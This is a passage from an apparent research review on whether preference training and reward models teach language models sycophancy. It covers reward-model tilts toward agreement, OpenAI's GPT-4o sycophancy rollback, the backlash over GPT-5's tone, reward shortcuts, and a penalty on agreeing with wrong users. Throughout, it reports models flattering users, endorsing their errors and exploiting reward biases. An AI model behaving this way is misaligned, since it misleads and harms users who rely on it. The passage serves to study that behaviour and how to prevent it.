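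The same arithmetic can also favor agreement over correction, which is a problem for honest-or-kind pairs. If annotators mildly prefer nine corrections in ten but reject the tenth by 99 to 1 because it is cruel, corrections win most comparisons but agreement still gets the higher average score. When every true reply in a dataset is harsh, many may be cruel enough for annotators to reject them that strongly.

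Real annotators won't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The researchers show that a positive average can then coexist with a negative gap, but only if the average is small compared with the model's errors. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by three percentage points on average, the gap must be positive whenever the first average exceeds 0.33. A steady 70% preference for the agreeing reply gives 0.85, well above that threshold.

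### Tilts in existing reward models and preference data

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

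The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These models scored the corrections higher on most prompts, but a policy trained on the scores would still be rewarded for endorsing the user's mistake on about a third of prompts.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They used a reward model to pick the best of N replies from a Llama-based policy that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Larger values of N produced more sycophantic picks on prompts where the reward model tilted towards agreement, and fewer on prompts where it tilted towards correction. A version of the policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version without it.

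The direction of the selection result is unsurprising, since the researchers had measured the tilt of the same reward model that picked the replies. The more useful finding is that a tilt measured on one model's replies carried over to another's. The size of the tilt is less certain. Instructions to support the user probably made the replies more encouraging as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect style rather than agreement. The reward models were also small, and few of the questions involved anyone's feelings.

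Requests for personal advice are closer to the novelist's situation. For the 2026 conference version of ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies, using 1,445 such requests from three preference datasets and 10,000 random pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed each of three behaviours.

| Share of replies that | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | Anthropic data: preferred | Anthropic data: rejected |
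|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the user's feelings or perspective | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Are indirect or hedged | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that preference data reward social sycophancy. But the differences are small, and they don't fit the pessimistic prediction. Accepting a user's framing, the closest of the three behaviours to endorsing a falsehood, was no more common in the preferred replies. Those replies had more sympathy and more hedging, both of which are compatible with telling the truth.

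Cheng and colleagues found a similar split when they trained a small Llama model with DPO. In their training pairs, the preferred reply affirmed the user only if people answering the same question had done so. Before training, the model validated users on advice questions 59 percentage points more often than people did. Training on pairs about validation brought it to 12 points below the human rate. Training on pairs about framing barely changed how often the model accepted the user's framing, which was 30 points above the human rate before and 32 after. If preference pairs change sympathetic wording more easily than they change whether a model challenges a premise, honest-or-kind pairs may teach less falsehood than the theory allows. But this was one model, trained to be less sycophantic, and models might learn to be more sycophantic more easily.

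### What people reward when the advice is about them

Annotators usually have no stake in the replies they compare, but people asking about their own lives do, and they seem to like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

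Participants rated the sycophantic advice 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted its source more, and were more willing to ask it for advice again. But the advice also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. A thumbs-up at the end of the conversation would have reflected their satisfaction but not their reduced willingness to make amends.

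One of the experiments with imagined disputes varied tone separately from content. Replies were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and each kind came in endorsing and disapproving versions. Endorsement raised quality ratings, trust and willingness to return, while tone alone had no significant effect on any of them. This is some of the best evidence that people reward pleasing content and not just friendly wording.

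Asking people to value honesty might not help much, since participants often described the sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". An annotator who makes the same mistake could choose the flattering reply while trying to choose the honest one.

Still, each participant dealt with and rated only one adviser, so these were not forced choices. Participants might have judged the replies differently if they had seen both side by side. A third party with no stake in the dispute might also prefer the disapproving reply. And the standard of truth was a moral verdict from Reddit, which is easier to dispute than a factual question such as whether muscle turns into fat.

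### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that gave users' approval more influence over training. The new version, whose release finished on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. One of the changes behind it was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published a few days earlier, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

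OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

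The mean reward gap suggests how an extra signal could have had such an effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement 0.85 higher than corrections. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal, corrections lead by 0.37. With the weight split equally, agreement leads by 0.18, so optimisation starts to push the policy towards agreement even though neither signal has changed.

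We can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused. The update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offered its explanation only as an early assessment. A thumbs-up also isn't a choice between an honest reply and a kind one. The episode does support the view that users' approval can favour agreement strongly enough to change a deployed model. But OpenAI said the primary reward signal had limited sycophancy until then, so a reward built partly from preferences doesn't necessarily teach a model to favour agreement.

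## The case that it learns a warm tone and little else

Because warmth is easier to detect than truth, a reward model trained on honest-or-kind pairs might learn to score only the wording of a reply. It would then give "You should be so proud of this" a high score whether or not the writer deserves the praise.

This is the warmth-only row of the earlier table, where 70% of annotators choose the kind reply. The gentle, accurate reply to the novelist ties for first with the gushing, false one. It would tie for last if the model rewarded falsehood. But a tie for first gives a policy no incentive to write the accurate reply rather than the false one.

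A reward model that ignores truth usually does less damage under optimisation than one that rewards falsehood. In the earlier example, the policy's drafts are 30% warm falsehoods, 35% warm corrections and 35% harsh corrections. Rewarding only warmth makes harsh corrections rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the other two, so falsehoods never exceed about 46% of replies, however strong the optimisation. If the model rewarded falsehood, falsehoods would approach 100% of replies.

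A rule that ignores truth is also easier to correct than one that penalises it. Suppose developers add a fact-checking signal that gives any true reply an extra half point. The gentle truth would score 0.5 higher than the warm falsehood under the warmth-only rule, but still 0.35 lower under the rule that penalises truth by 0.85.

The 46% ceiling depends on the policy, though. If all the policy's corrections are harsh, every warm draft is false, so rewarding warmth pushes the policy towards falsehood as surely as rewarding falsehood would.

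Policies can also change their tone easily. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, produced a requested tone in 98.67% of attempts but a requested format in only 66%. The paper suggests that policies exploit a bias more readily when it favours features they can already produce.

Reward models can learn to rely on flattery planted in their training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding a sycophantic phrase to part of a general preference dataset, so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the better reply. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model was generally the least accurate of the methods compared, especially when much of the data contained the phrase. In a similar experiment, *Debiasing Reward Models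 by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) found that a plain reward model's worst-case accuracy was 47%, no better than the 49% from random scores. But that model was a small network built on BERT, an old language model that may have lacked the knowledge to answer many of the questions, whereas a modern reward model has more knowledge to counteract the flattery.

### Changing one feature of a reply

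To find out whether a reward model responds to warmth itself, researchers need replies that differ only in warmth. In an existing dataset, the cold replies may also be shorter or contain more typos, so comparing the average scores of warm and cold replies doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. Asking a language model to rewrite each cold reply warmly is better, but the rewriter will probably fix the typos too.

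Rewriting a reply to change its tone can also polish its prose, which distorts the comparison. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true, harsh reply to a novelist scores 0.2 and a warm rewrite of it scores 1.3. Making the warm version harsh again gives a score of 0.6, not 0.2, because the rewriter has also polished the prose. Comparing the original with the warm rewrite would put the value of warmth at 1.1, but comparing the two rewrites, which are equally polished, puts it at 0.7.

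Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the feature being tested. Rewriting for warmth could easily break the first condition. A rewriter asked for warmth may soften "An agent would bin it" to "Some agents might pass", and a rewriter asked for harshness may sharpen it again. The change in content then doesn't cancel, so the measured effect of tone includes the reward model's response to truth.

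Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test four reward models on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophantic wording. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of preference data. The researchers used 100 pairs of replies for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

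On average across the five features, the reward models moderately favoured replies with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36 with their choices), while people mildly disfavoured them (−0.12). The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, 40.6% for sycophantic wording, and about 13% for list formatting.

The jargon result shows how reward models can learn a shortcut. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators chose that reply 54.4% of the time, perhaps because jargon often accompanies expertise. When a rewriter added jargon to a reply without adding expertise, people chose it only 20.9% of the time. The reward models still chose it 47.5% of the time, so they seem to have learned to reward the jargon itself.

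Sycophantic wording doesn't fit this pattern. The researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to validate the user's view and mirror their language. The reward models chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did, roughly half the time. Language models used as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. This suggests that a reward model trained on honest-or-kind pairs could learn a stronger preference for agreeable wording if an AI judge labelled the pairs than if people did.

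The reward models matched people's overall rate but disagreed with them on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. The people's own choices were close to random. The researchers measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The average for sycophantic wording was 74.1%, while three people choosing at random would average 75%. People may have had no consistent preference about this wording, in which case no model could have predicted their choices well.

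The experiment also can't show whether the reward models would have detected a falsehood, because the questions asked for opinions. It does weaken the claim that reward models generally overvalue agreeable wording, though a model trained only on choices between honest and kind replies could still learn to overvalue it.

### Style over substance, but not always warm style

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, varied warmth separately from content. They had GPT-4o write replies taking opposite stances on questions such as whether family is important, then rewrite each reply in 16 styles. They tested four language models as judges and two trained reward models. When given no information about the user, these systems tended to choose cold, formal replies over warm ones, although the preference was not significant for all six.

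The researchers then described a user's values and preferred style, and had the systems choose between a reply with the right stance but the wrong style and one with the right style but the wrong stance. All six systems chose the preferred style more often, by an average margin of about 33 percentage points. This is evidence that style can outweigh content, but not that reward models start out favouring warmth.

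A reward model that starts with a negative weight on warmth could learn something worse from honest-or-kind pairs than one that starts neutral. In the two-weight model, suppose training starts with a weight of zero on truth and −0.3 on warmth, and the network detects both equally easily. If 70% of annotators choose the kind reply, the weights end at about −0.58 on truth and 0.28 on warmth. The model then penalises truth twice as much as it rewards warmth. If both weights had started at zero, the penalty and the reward would be equal.

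### Whether style is a separate feature inside the model

A reward model represents each reply as a list of several thousand numbers. Its final layer multiplies them by a fixed set of weights and adds the results to get the score. To find how the model represents hedging, for example, researchers can average the lists for hedged replies, average the lists for the same replies without hedging, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible lists. If it captures only hedging, researchers can remove it from every reply's list without disturbing the model's other judgements.

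In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the hedging direction from the models made this drop much smaller, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

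| Reward model | Favours the user's answer when it is wrong | Favours the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favoured the user's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The warmth-only prediction describes this kind of indifference to truth, although DeBERTa favoured agreement rather than warmth. The four newer models clearly responded to truth as well, but they learned from general preference data rather than from honest-or-kind pairs alone.

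Fein and colleagues could not make the models favour wrong suggestions less often without losing some useful agreement or causing other problems. This makes sense, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of giving a correct answer. Warmth may be easier to remove because, like hedging, it shows up in stock phrases, but they did not test this. The test would need warm and cold versions of the same content, because subtracting the honest replies from the kind ones in honest-or-kind pairs would give a direction that mixes warmth with falsehood. Removing that direction would weaken the model's response to both.

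In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured how closely such directions line up with the final layer's weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one reward model, agreement scored 0.34, the highest of six concepts. In another it scored only 0.07, so the answer may differ from one reward model to the next. Even the 0.34 is hard to interpret, because confidence and hedging, which are nearly opposites, scored 0.26 and 0.25 in the same model. All six directions may share something more general, such as how elaborate a reply is. In a direct test, both models scored sycophantic replies lower, but the test used only two pairs.

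In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that style overlaps with other features. They paired good answers with flawed ones that contained fake authorities, broken reasoning or missing caveats. Many of the flawed answers were about law and compliance and were similar in length and structure to the good ones. For each of eight reward models, they took pairs where the model had preferred the flawed answer and found the directions that separated it from the good one. These directions overlapped with a general style direction, with an average cosine of 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

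The researchers then edited each model's final layer to remove some of these directions. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, removing style alone lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Removing only the part unrelated to style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. If style were a separate feature causing most of the errors, removing it alone should have helped more. But their style direction came from contrasting long answers with short ones, so it probably reflects elaborateness more than warmth.

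### Why training leaves shortcuts in place

Once a reward model that scores only warmth predicts the 70–30 split in honest-or-kind pairs, the training updates from annotators who chose the kind reply cancel those from annotators who chose the honest one, so nothing in the data trains the model to learn about truth.

General preference data contains pairs that contradict the shortcut, but reward models can still rely on it. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on ordinary preference pairs. The model chose the better reply in 91.3% of a benchmark's easy comparisons but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface features are a poor guide.

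The researchers tried to reduce this reliance during training by neutralising surface features of the chosen reply, such as its formatting, length and tone, and checking how much its lead over the rejected reply changed. They gave less weight to pairs whose lead changed a lot. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose to 50% when they repeated the check throughout training, but fell to 38.5% when they checked only once, before training began. They explain that the model has not yet come to rely on shortcuts at that stage, so the check picks out the wrong pairs.

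Repeated checks would do little for honest-or-kind pairs. If the model relied on warmth, removing the sympathetic wording from a winning kind reply would nearly always shrink its lead. The procedure would then give almost all those pairs less weight, but it would have no other pairs from which the model could learn to value truth.

Penalising one bias can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy against a reward model with an added penalty for length. The replies became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A penalty on warm wording might likewise lead a policy to agree with users in a neutral tone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish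 a successful correction from one that replaces one bias with another, so developers also have to examine what the policy writes after optimisation.

### When rewarding warmth is a mistake

Warmth may be part of what annotators are trying to judge. A novelist may be more likely to revise a chapter if the bad news about it is delivered gently, and an annotator who prefers a gentle truth to a harsh one is not making an error. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious only if it makes no difference to a reply's true value once the other features are fixed. By that definition, warmth is often not spurious, and a reward model should give it some weight.

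If a policy can be both honest and kind, it matters more that the reward model gives truth a positive weight than that it weights truth above warmth. A reward model with weights of 1 on truth and 1.85 on warmth scores a warm falsehood above a harsh truth, but it scores a gentle, accurate reply above both, so a policy that can write such replies gets the most reward for them. A reward model with weights of 0 on truth and 0.2 on warmth also scores the warm falsehood above the harsh truth, though by a smaller margin, and it never scores the gentle truth above the warm falsehood. The relative weights matter more when softening the message would make it less true, or when the policy can produce warmth more easily than accuracy.

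It is less clear how much weight warmth deserves. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues on advice about personal disputes, a warm tone alone had no significant effect on people's ratings, and participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study showed no clear preference for agreeable wording. These results are averages, so warmth could still matter a great deal to some people or in some situations. Training for warmth may also affect accuracy, though *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* finds that the effect varies with the task, the model and the training method.

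## The case that it learns bluntness

A developer who worries about flattery might tell annotators to put honesty first. Suppose nine in ten then choose the true, harsh reply to the novelist. Besides being true, that reply is rude, gives bad news and contradicts what the novelist hoped to hear. If every pair follows this pattern, the reward model may learn to give high scores to rudeness, bad news or disagreement.

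Each of these rules would fit the labels, but each leads to a different error. If the model rewards harshness, "An agent would bin it" beats the gentle version of the same advice 90% of the time. If it rewards bad news, it gives higher scores to criticism of a chapter that is ready to send. If it rewards disagreement, and the novelist correctly writes, "I think my opening drags," a reply insisting that the opening is fine scores higher. The model then rewards a comforting falsehood, even though the instruction was to put honesty first.

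Training would probably mix these rules. If we leave out bad news and assume that truth, warmth and agreement are equally easy to detect and that all three weights start at zero, training splits the gap of 2.2 evenly, giving weights of 0.73 on truth and −0.73 each on warmth and agreement. (Reversing the preference labels would reverse all three signs.) When the chapter is good, the reward for truth and the penalty for agreement cancel, so a gentle, true "yes" scores the same as a gentle, false "no". A harsh, false "no" beats the gentle, true "yes" 68% of the time.

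An inherited preference for warmth would help with only part of this. If the weight on warmth starts at 1 instead of zero, it ends at about −0.07, so tact hardly affects the score of a truthful reply. But the weight on agreement ends at −1.07, so telling a good writer that the chapter is good still adds nothing to the score.

General preference data doesn't seem to produce such contrary models. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually favoured a user's answer when it was right. But general data contains many pairs in which the better reply agrees with the user, and honest-or-kind pairs contain none.

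### Resisting pressure and ignoring evidence

The closest experiment is in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained policies on pairs in which the preferred reply always resists the user, to find out whether the policies would also resist users who had good evidence.

The test has two turns. The model first answers a factual question. If the answer is right, the user names a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" Switching to a wrong answer counts as unsupported yielding. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a note containing evidence for the right one, and correcting the answer counts as rational updating. For example, a model that credits Violin Concerto No. 1 to Tchaikovsky should change its answer after reading a note about Max Bruch's concerto of that name. In a second version of the evidence test, the user presents the same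 note as their own claim, starting with "I think".

Ma and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Before further training, the models' average yielding rates ranged from 17% to 74%, and their average updating rates from 54% to 64%. They then used DPO to teach each model to keep its correct answers under pressure. For Llama-3.1-8B, this took only 336 pairs and changed the rates by the following percentage points:

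| Questions | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

Across four models, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse. The four combinations where yielding did not fall all involved Qwen3-8B, which yielded least before training and yielded more afterward.

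The largest loss in the table, on the true-or-false questions, is hard to interpret. A model that reversed its answer whenever anyone replied would score 100% on both yielding and updating without reading the evidence. Some of the lost updating may therefore have been indiscriminate reversal, and the researchers didn't include a condition with an irrelevant note to measure it. The maths problems have five options, so reversal can't explain the loss there as easily. Updating on those problems fell almost three times as much when the worked solution appeared as the user's claim as when it appeared as a reference note. We would expect this if the model had learned to distrust users instead of weighing what they tell it.

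Training Llama-3.1-8B both to hold firm under pressure and to accept good evidence helped it considerably. On the true-or-false claims, its yielding to pressure still fell by 26 points and its updating on good evidence rose slightly. But on the maths problems its yielding rose by 11 points, and across all the models a trade-off remained in seven of the 16 combinations.

Ma and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone also made updating worse in nine of the 13 combinations where yielding fell, so one-sided examples seem to be enough, even without forced choices. They also found that yielding and updating rely on some of the same neurons. Of the 50 neurons that most affected each behaviour, between 38% and 90% were the same, depending on the model and the questions.

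Larger models show a similar connection. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two of OpenAI's on questions where a user or a more credible source suggested a different answer. Half the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time against 78%, but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources, such as an expert or a textbook, only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions warning models against deferring to users also made them less likely to accept the credible sources' suggestions.

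These results concern facts, but the novelist wants feedback. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad disabled 1,000 weights that supported factual sycophancy in each of two smaller models, which also made the models less responsive to credible sources. The researchers found no consistent evidence that excessive praise of users' work relies on the same mechanism, so a model might learn to stop flattering novelists without becoming stubborn about facts. Neither study varied tone, so both support the prediction about disagreement much better than the one about harshness.

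### Penalising agreement only when the user is wrong

Developers could leave the labels alone and correct the reward afterwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest correction that stops optimisation from making a policy more sycophantic:

corrected score = score − λ × agreement × error

Agreement is 1 or 0 as before, and error is 1 if the user is wrong and 0 if the user is right, so the penalty λ applies only to agreement with a mistake. Its size is

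λ = max(0, (1/k) × log(M₁ / M₀))

where k is the optimisation pressure, M₁ is the average of e^(k × score) over the agreeing replies that the starting policy writes, and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. If optimisation wouldn't have increased agreement anyway, λ is zero.

In the earlier example, optimisation with k = 2 raised wrong agreement from 30% of replies to 70%. The formula gives a penalty of λ = 0.85, which cancels the agreeing drafts' lead and keeps their share at 30%, so the flattery the policy started with remains.

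It also doesn't penalize kindness. In the version of the example where the reward model rewards only warmth and half the corrections are warm, the penalty is 0.26. Wrong agreement stays at 30% of replies, while warm corrections rise from 35% to 59% and harsh ones fall to 11%. Training on pairs where the harsh reply always wins could instead shift the policy toward harsh replies.

If developers instead leave out the error term and penalise all agreement, the policy gives less praise even when praise is correct. Suppose the chapter is ready, 80% of the draft replies correctly say so, and the reward model scores those replies 0.85 above the others. With k = 2 and no penalty, optimisation raises the share of correct replies to 96%. A penalty of 0.85 on all agreement keeps it at 80%. If the developers choose a penalty of 2 to reduce flattery further, the share falls to 29%.

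The correction therefore needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and error. Agreement is hard to detect because users often only imply their views, and a neutral reply can resemble a soft endorsement. The paper suggests using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier or a signal read from the model's own activations, but warns that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes. Detecting error requires judging the chapter, which a hurried annotator may not have done.

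The paper proves that its penalty is the smallest that works in theory, but doesn't test it in training. It cites Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. It is unclear how much useful agreement the smaller penalty would preserve.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was too cold

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related penalty in a deployed model. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

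OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), published at the launch on 7 August, described the new model as "less effusively agreeable" and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. Many users were unhappy, and on 15 August the company announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because of feedback that it "felt too formal". In the statement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025) introduced a successor that was "warmer by default", with more tone settings because people's preferences vary.

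Too many things changed at once to conclude that the penalty on sycophancy made the model cold. GPT-5 was a new system that replaced a familiar one. The component that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer broke for part of the launch period, which made the model seem "way dumber", according to a note from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports that users also complained about shorter answers, slower replies and tighter usage limits. People who post complaints are also not a random sample of users, though paid evaluators at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, slightly preferred GPT-4o too.

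A formal tone is also much milder than the bluntness in this prediction. GPT-5 would support the prediction if it disputed users who were right or criticised good work, but OpenAI's sycophancy scores don't measure either. A cold tone alone may do little harm to accuracy, since models fine-tuned to sound cold mostly stayed as accurate as before. The episode does show that a model can become less sycophantic by its developer's measures and still disappoint people with its tone. If OpenAI's internal tests are right, the company then restored some warmth without bringing the sycophancy back.

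### Staying warm while holding firm

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that a model can be firm without being cold. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, started from the finding that training models on warm conversations can make them more willing to comply with harmful requests. They suspected that this happens because the assistant in those conversations seldom has to refuse or disagree with anyone.

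Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 exchanges so that the user became disagreeable, meaning sceptical, direct and resistant to social pressure, while the assistant stayed warm and tried to calm things down. A second version changed only the users, and a third only made the assistant warmer. The researchers ran supervised fine-tuning on four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using each version, then tested the resulting models on 300 harmful instructions and 265 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

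Models trained on conversations between disagreeable users and warm assistants gave fewer harmful replies on both tests than models trained on ordinary warm conversations. All four also became warmer than they were before fine-tuning. The warmth score is based on how much more probability a small language model assigns to a reply after a phrase like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said".

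| Model | Warmth before | Disagreeable users only | Disagreeable users, warm assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Changing only the users recovered much of the safety, but warmth fell on two of the four models. Adding warm assistant replies raised warmth on three models and left it unchanged on the fourth.

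The safety gains are less certain than their consistent direction suggests. Only three of the eight differences from ordinary warmth training were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The scoring was also crude, because a reply to a harmful instruction counted as safe if it contained one of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A sympathetic apology followed by harmful advice could therefore pass. Cheung and Yang also chose low agreeableness from ten personality profiles partly because it did best on one of these tests with Llama-3.1-8B, although they didn't use the other three models to make that choice.

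The experiment counts against the idea that a model must become colder to become firmer, at least when its training data includes warm replies to difficult users. But refusing to explain how to hurt someone is different from telling a novelist that a chapter isn't ready, and the experiment doesn't measure factual accuracy under pressure or honesty about users' work. It also used no preference pairs.

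## The case that the comparisons do less harm than feared

A reward model that favours comforting falsehood, empty warmth or bluntness fails to account for something a thoughtful annotator would consider. On the optimistic prediction, a reward model can do better, because a capable one might learn to tell from the user's message whether the person wants comfort or the truth. A more modest reason for optimism is that models may already be sycophantic before preference training, in which case a batch of honest-or-kind pairs may not make them much more so.

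### When people want a kind lie

Most people don't think sparing someone's feelings is enough to justify a lie. In *Community standards of deception* (2022), the behavioural scientist Emma Levine finds that people consider a lie ethical, and want others to lie to them, when the lie prevents unnecessary harm. Whether the harm is unnecessary depends on how much the truth would hurt and whether the person could learn from it or act on it. One participant wanted friends to be honest about a bad outfit while there was still time to change, but not once they were out at a bar.

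An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, describes one of the experiments. Participants read about a manager who has a list of employees to lay off within the next month. One of those employees drops in on a Friday afternoon and asks how the reorganisation is going. Just under 23% of participants thought it acceptable for the manager to lie. When participants learned that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% did.

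Most participants also accepted lies to people who were dying, emotionally fragile or likely to be confused by the truth. They accepted lies that helped someone save face in public or concentrate on something important, and those about matters that were trivial, subjective or beyond the person's control. By these standards, the novelist should usually hear the truth, because they can still revise the chapter. If the book had already gone to press and the launch party were that evening, many people would prefer the kind reply.

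A reward model could in principle learn this pattern if the message mentions the wedding, just as it could learn different gaps for medicines and poems. But people can find a lie acceptable without preferring it, so real choices between an honest and a kind reply might favour honesty more than the layoff figures suggest.

Levine also asked some participants to imagine telling the lie, some to imagine hearing it and some to judge it as third parties. Most people in each group endorsed lying when the truth would do considerable immediate harm and have little value later. She notes that in less clear-cut cases, people who tell kind lies often approve of them when the people who hear them do not.

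Murthy and colleagues took their three weights (on the truth, the listener's feelings and how the speaker comes across) from a model of polite speech by Yoon and colleagues (2020). The weights can change with the speaker's goals, so one person may be frank about a cake on one occasion and tactful on another without holding inconsistent values. The optimistic prediction holds only if a reward model learns when the weights should change.

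There are two reasons to be cautious about copying human standards. First, the deciding facts are often missing from the message. A novelist who asks whether a chapter is ready may not mention that it went to forty agents yesterday. Second, according to Levine, a lie that protects someone from unnecessary harm can make them trust the liar's intentions more, but any lie makes them less likely to believe the liar's words. That loss of credibility may matter more for an assistant than for a friend, since people consult an assistant largely for information.

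### Preference data rewards agreement only weakly

We can only tell whether annotators' choices follow the situation in this way if the data records whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) audited three large sets of human choices for this purpose in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website ask questions and vote between two models' answers. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

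The Meta researchers used an AI grader to find each user's claims and judge whether they were valid. The grader also scored how much each reply agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. It found at least one claim in 41,783 of the comparisons. The margin in the table below is the share of pairs where people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share where they preferred the less agreeable one.

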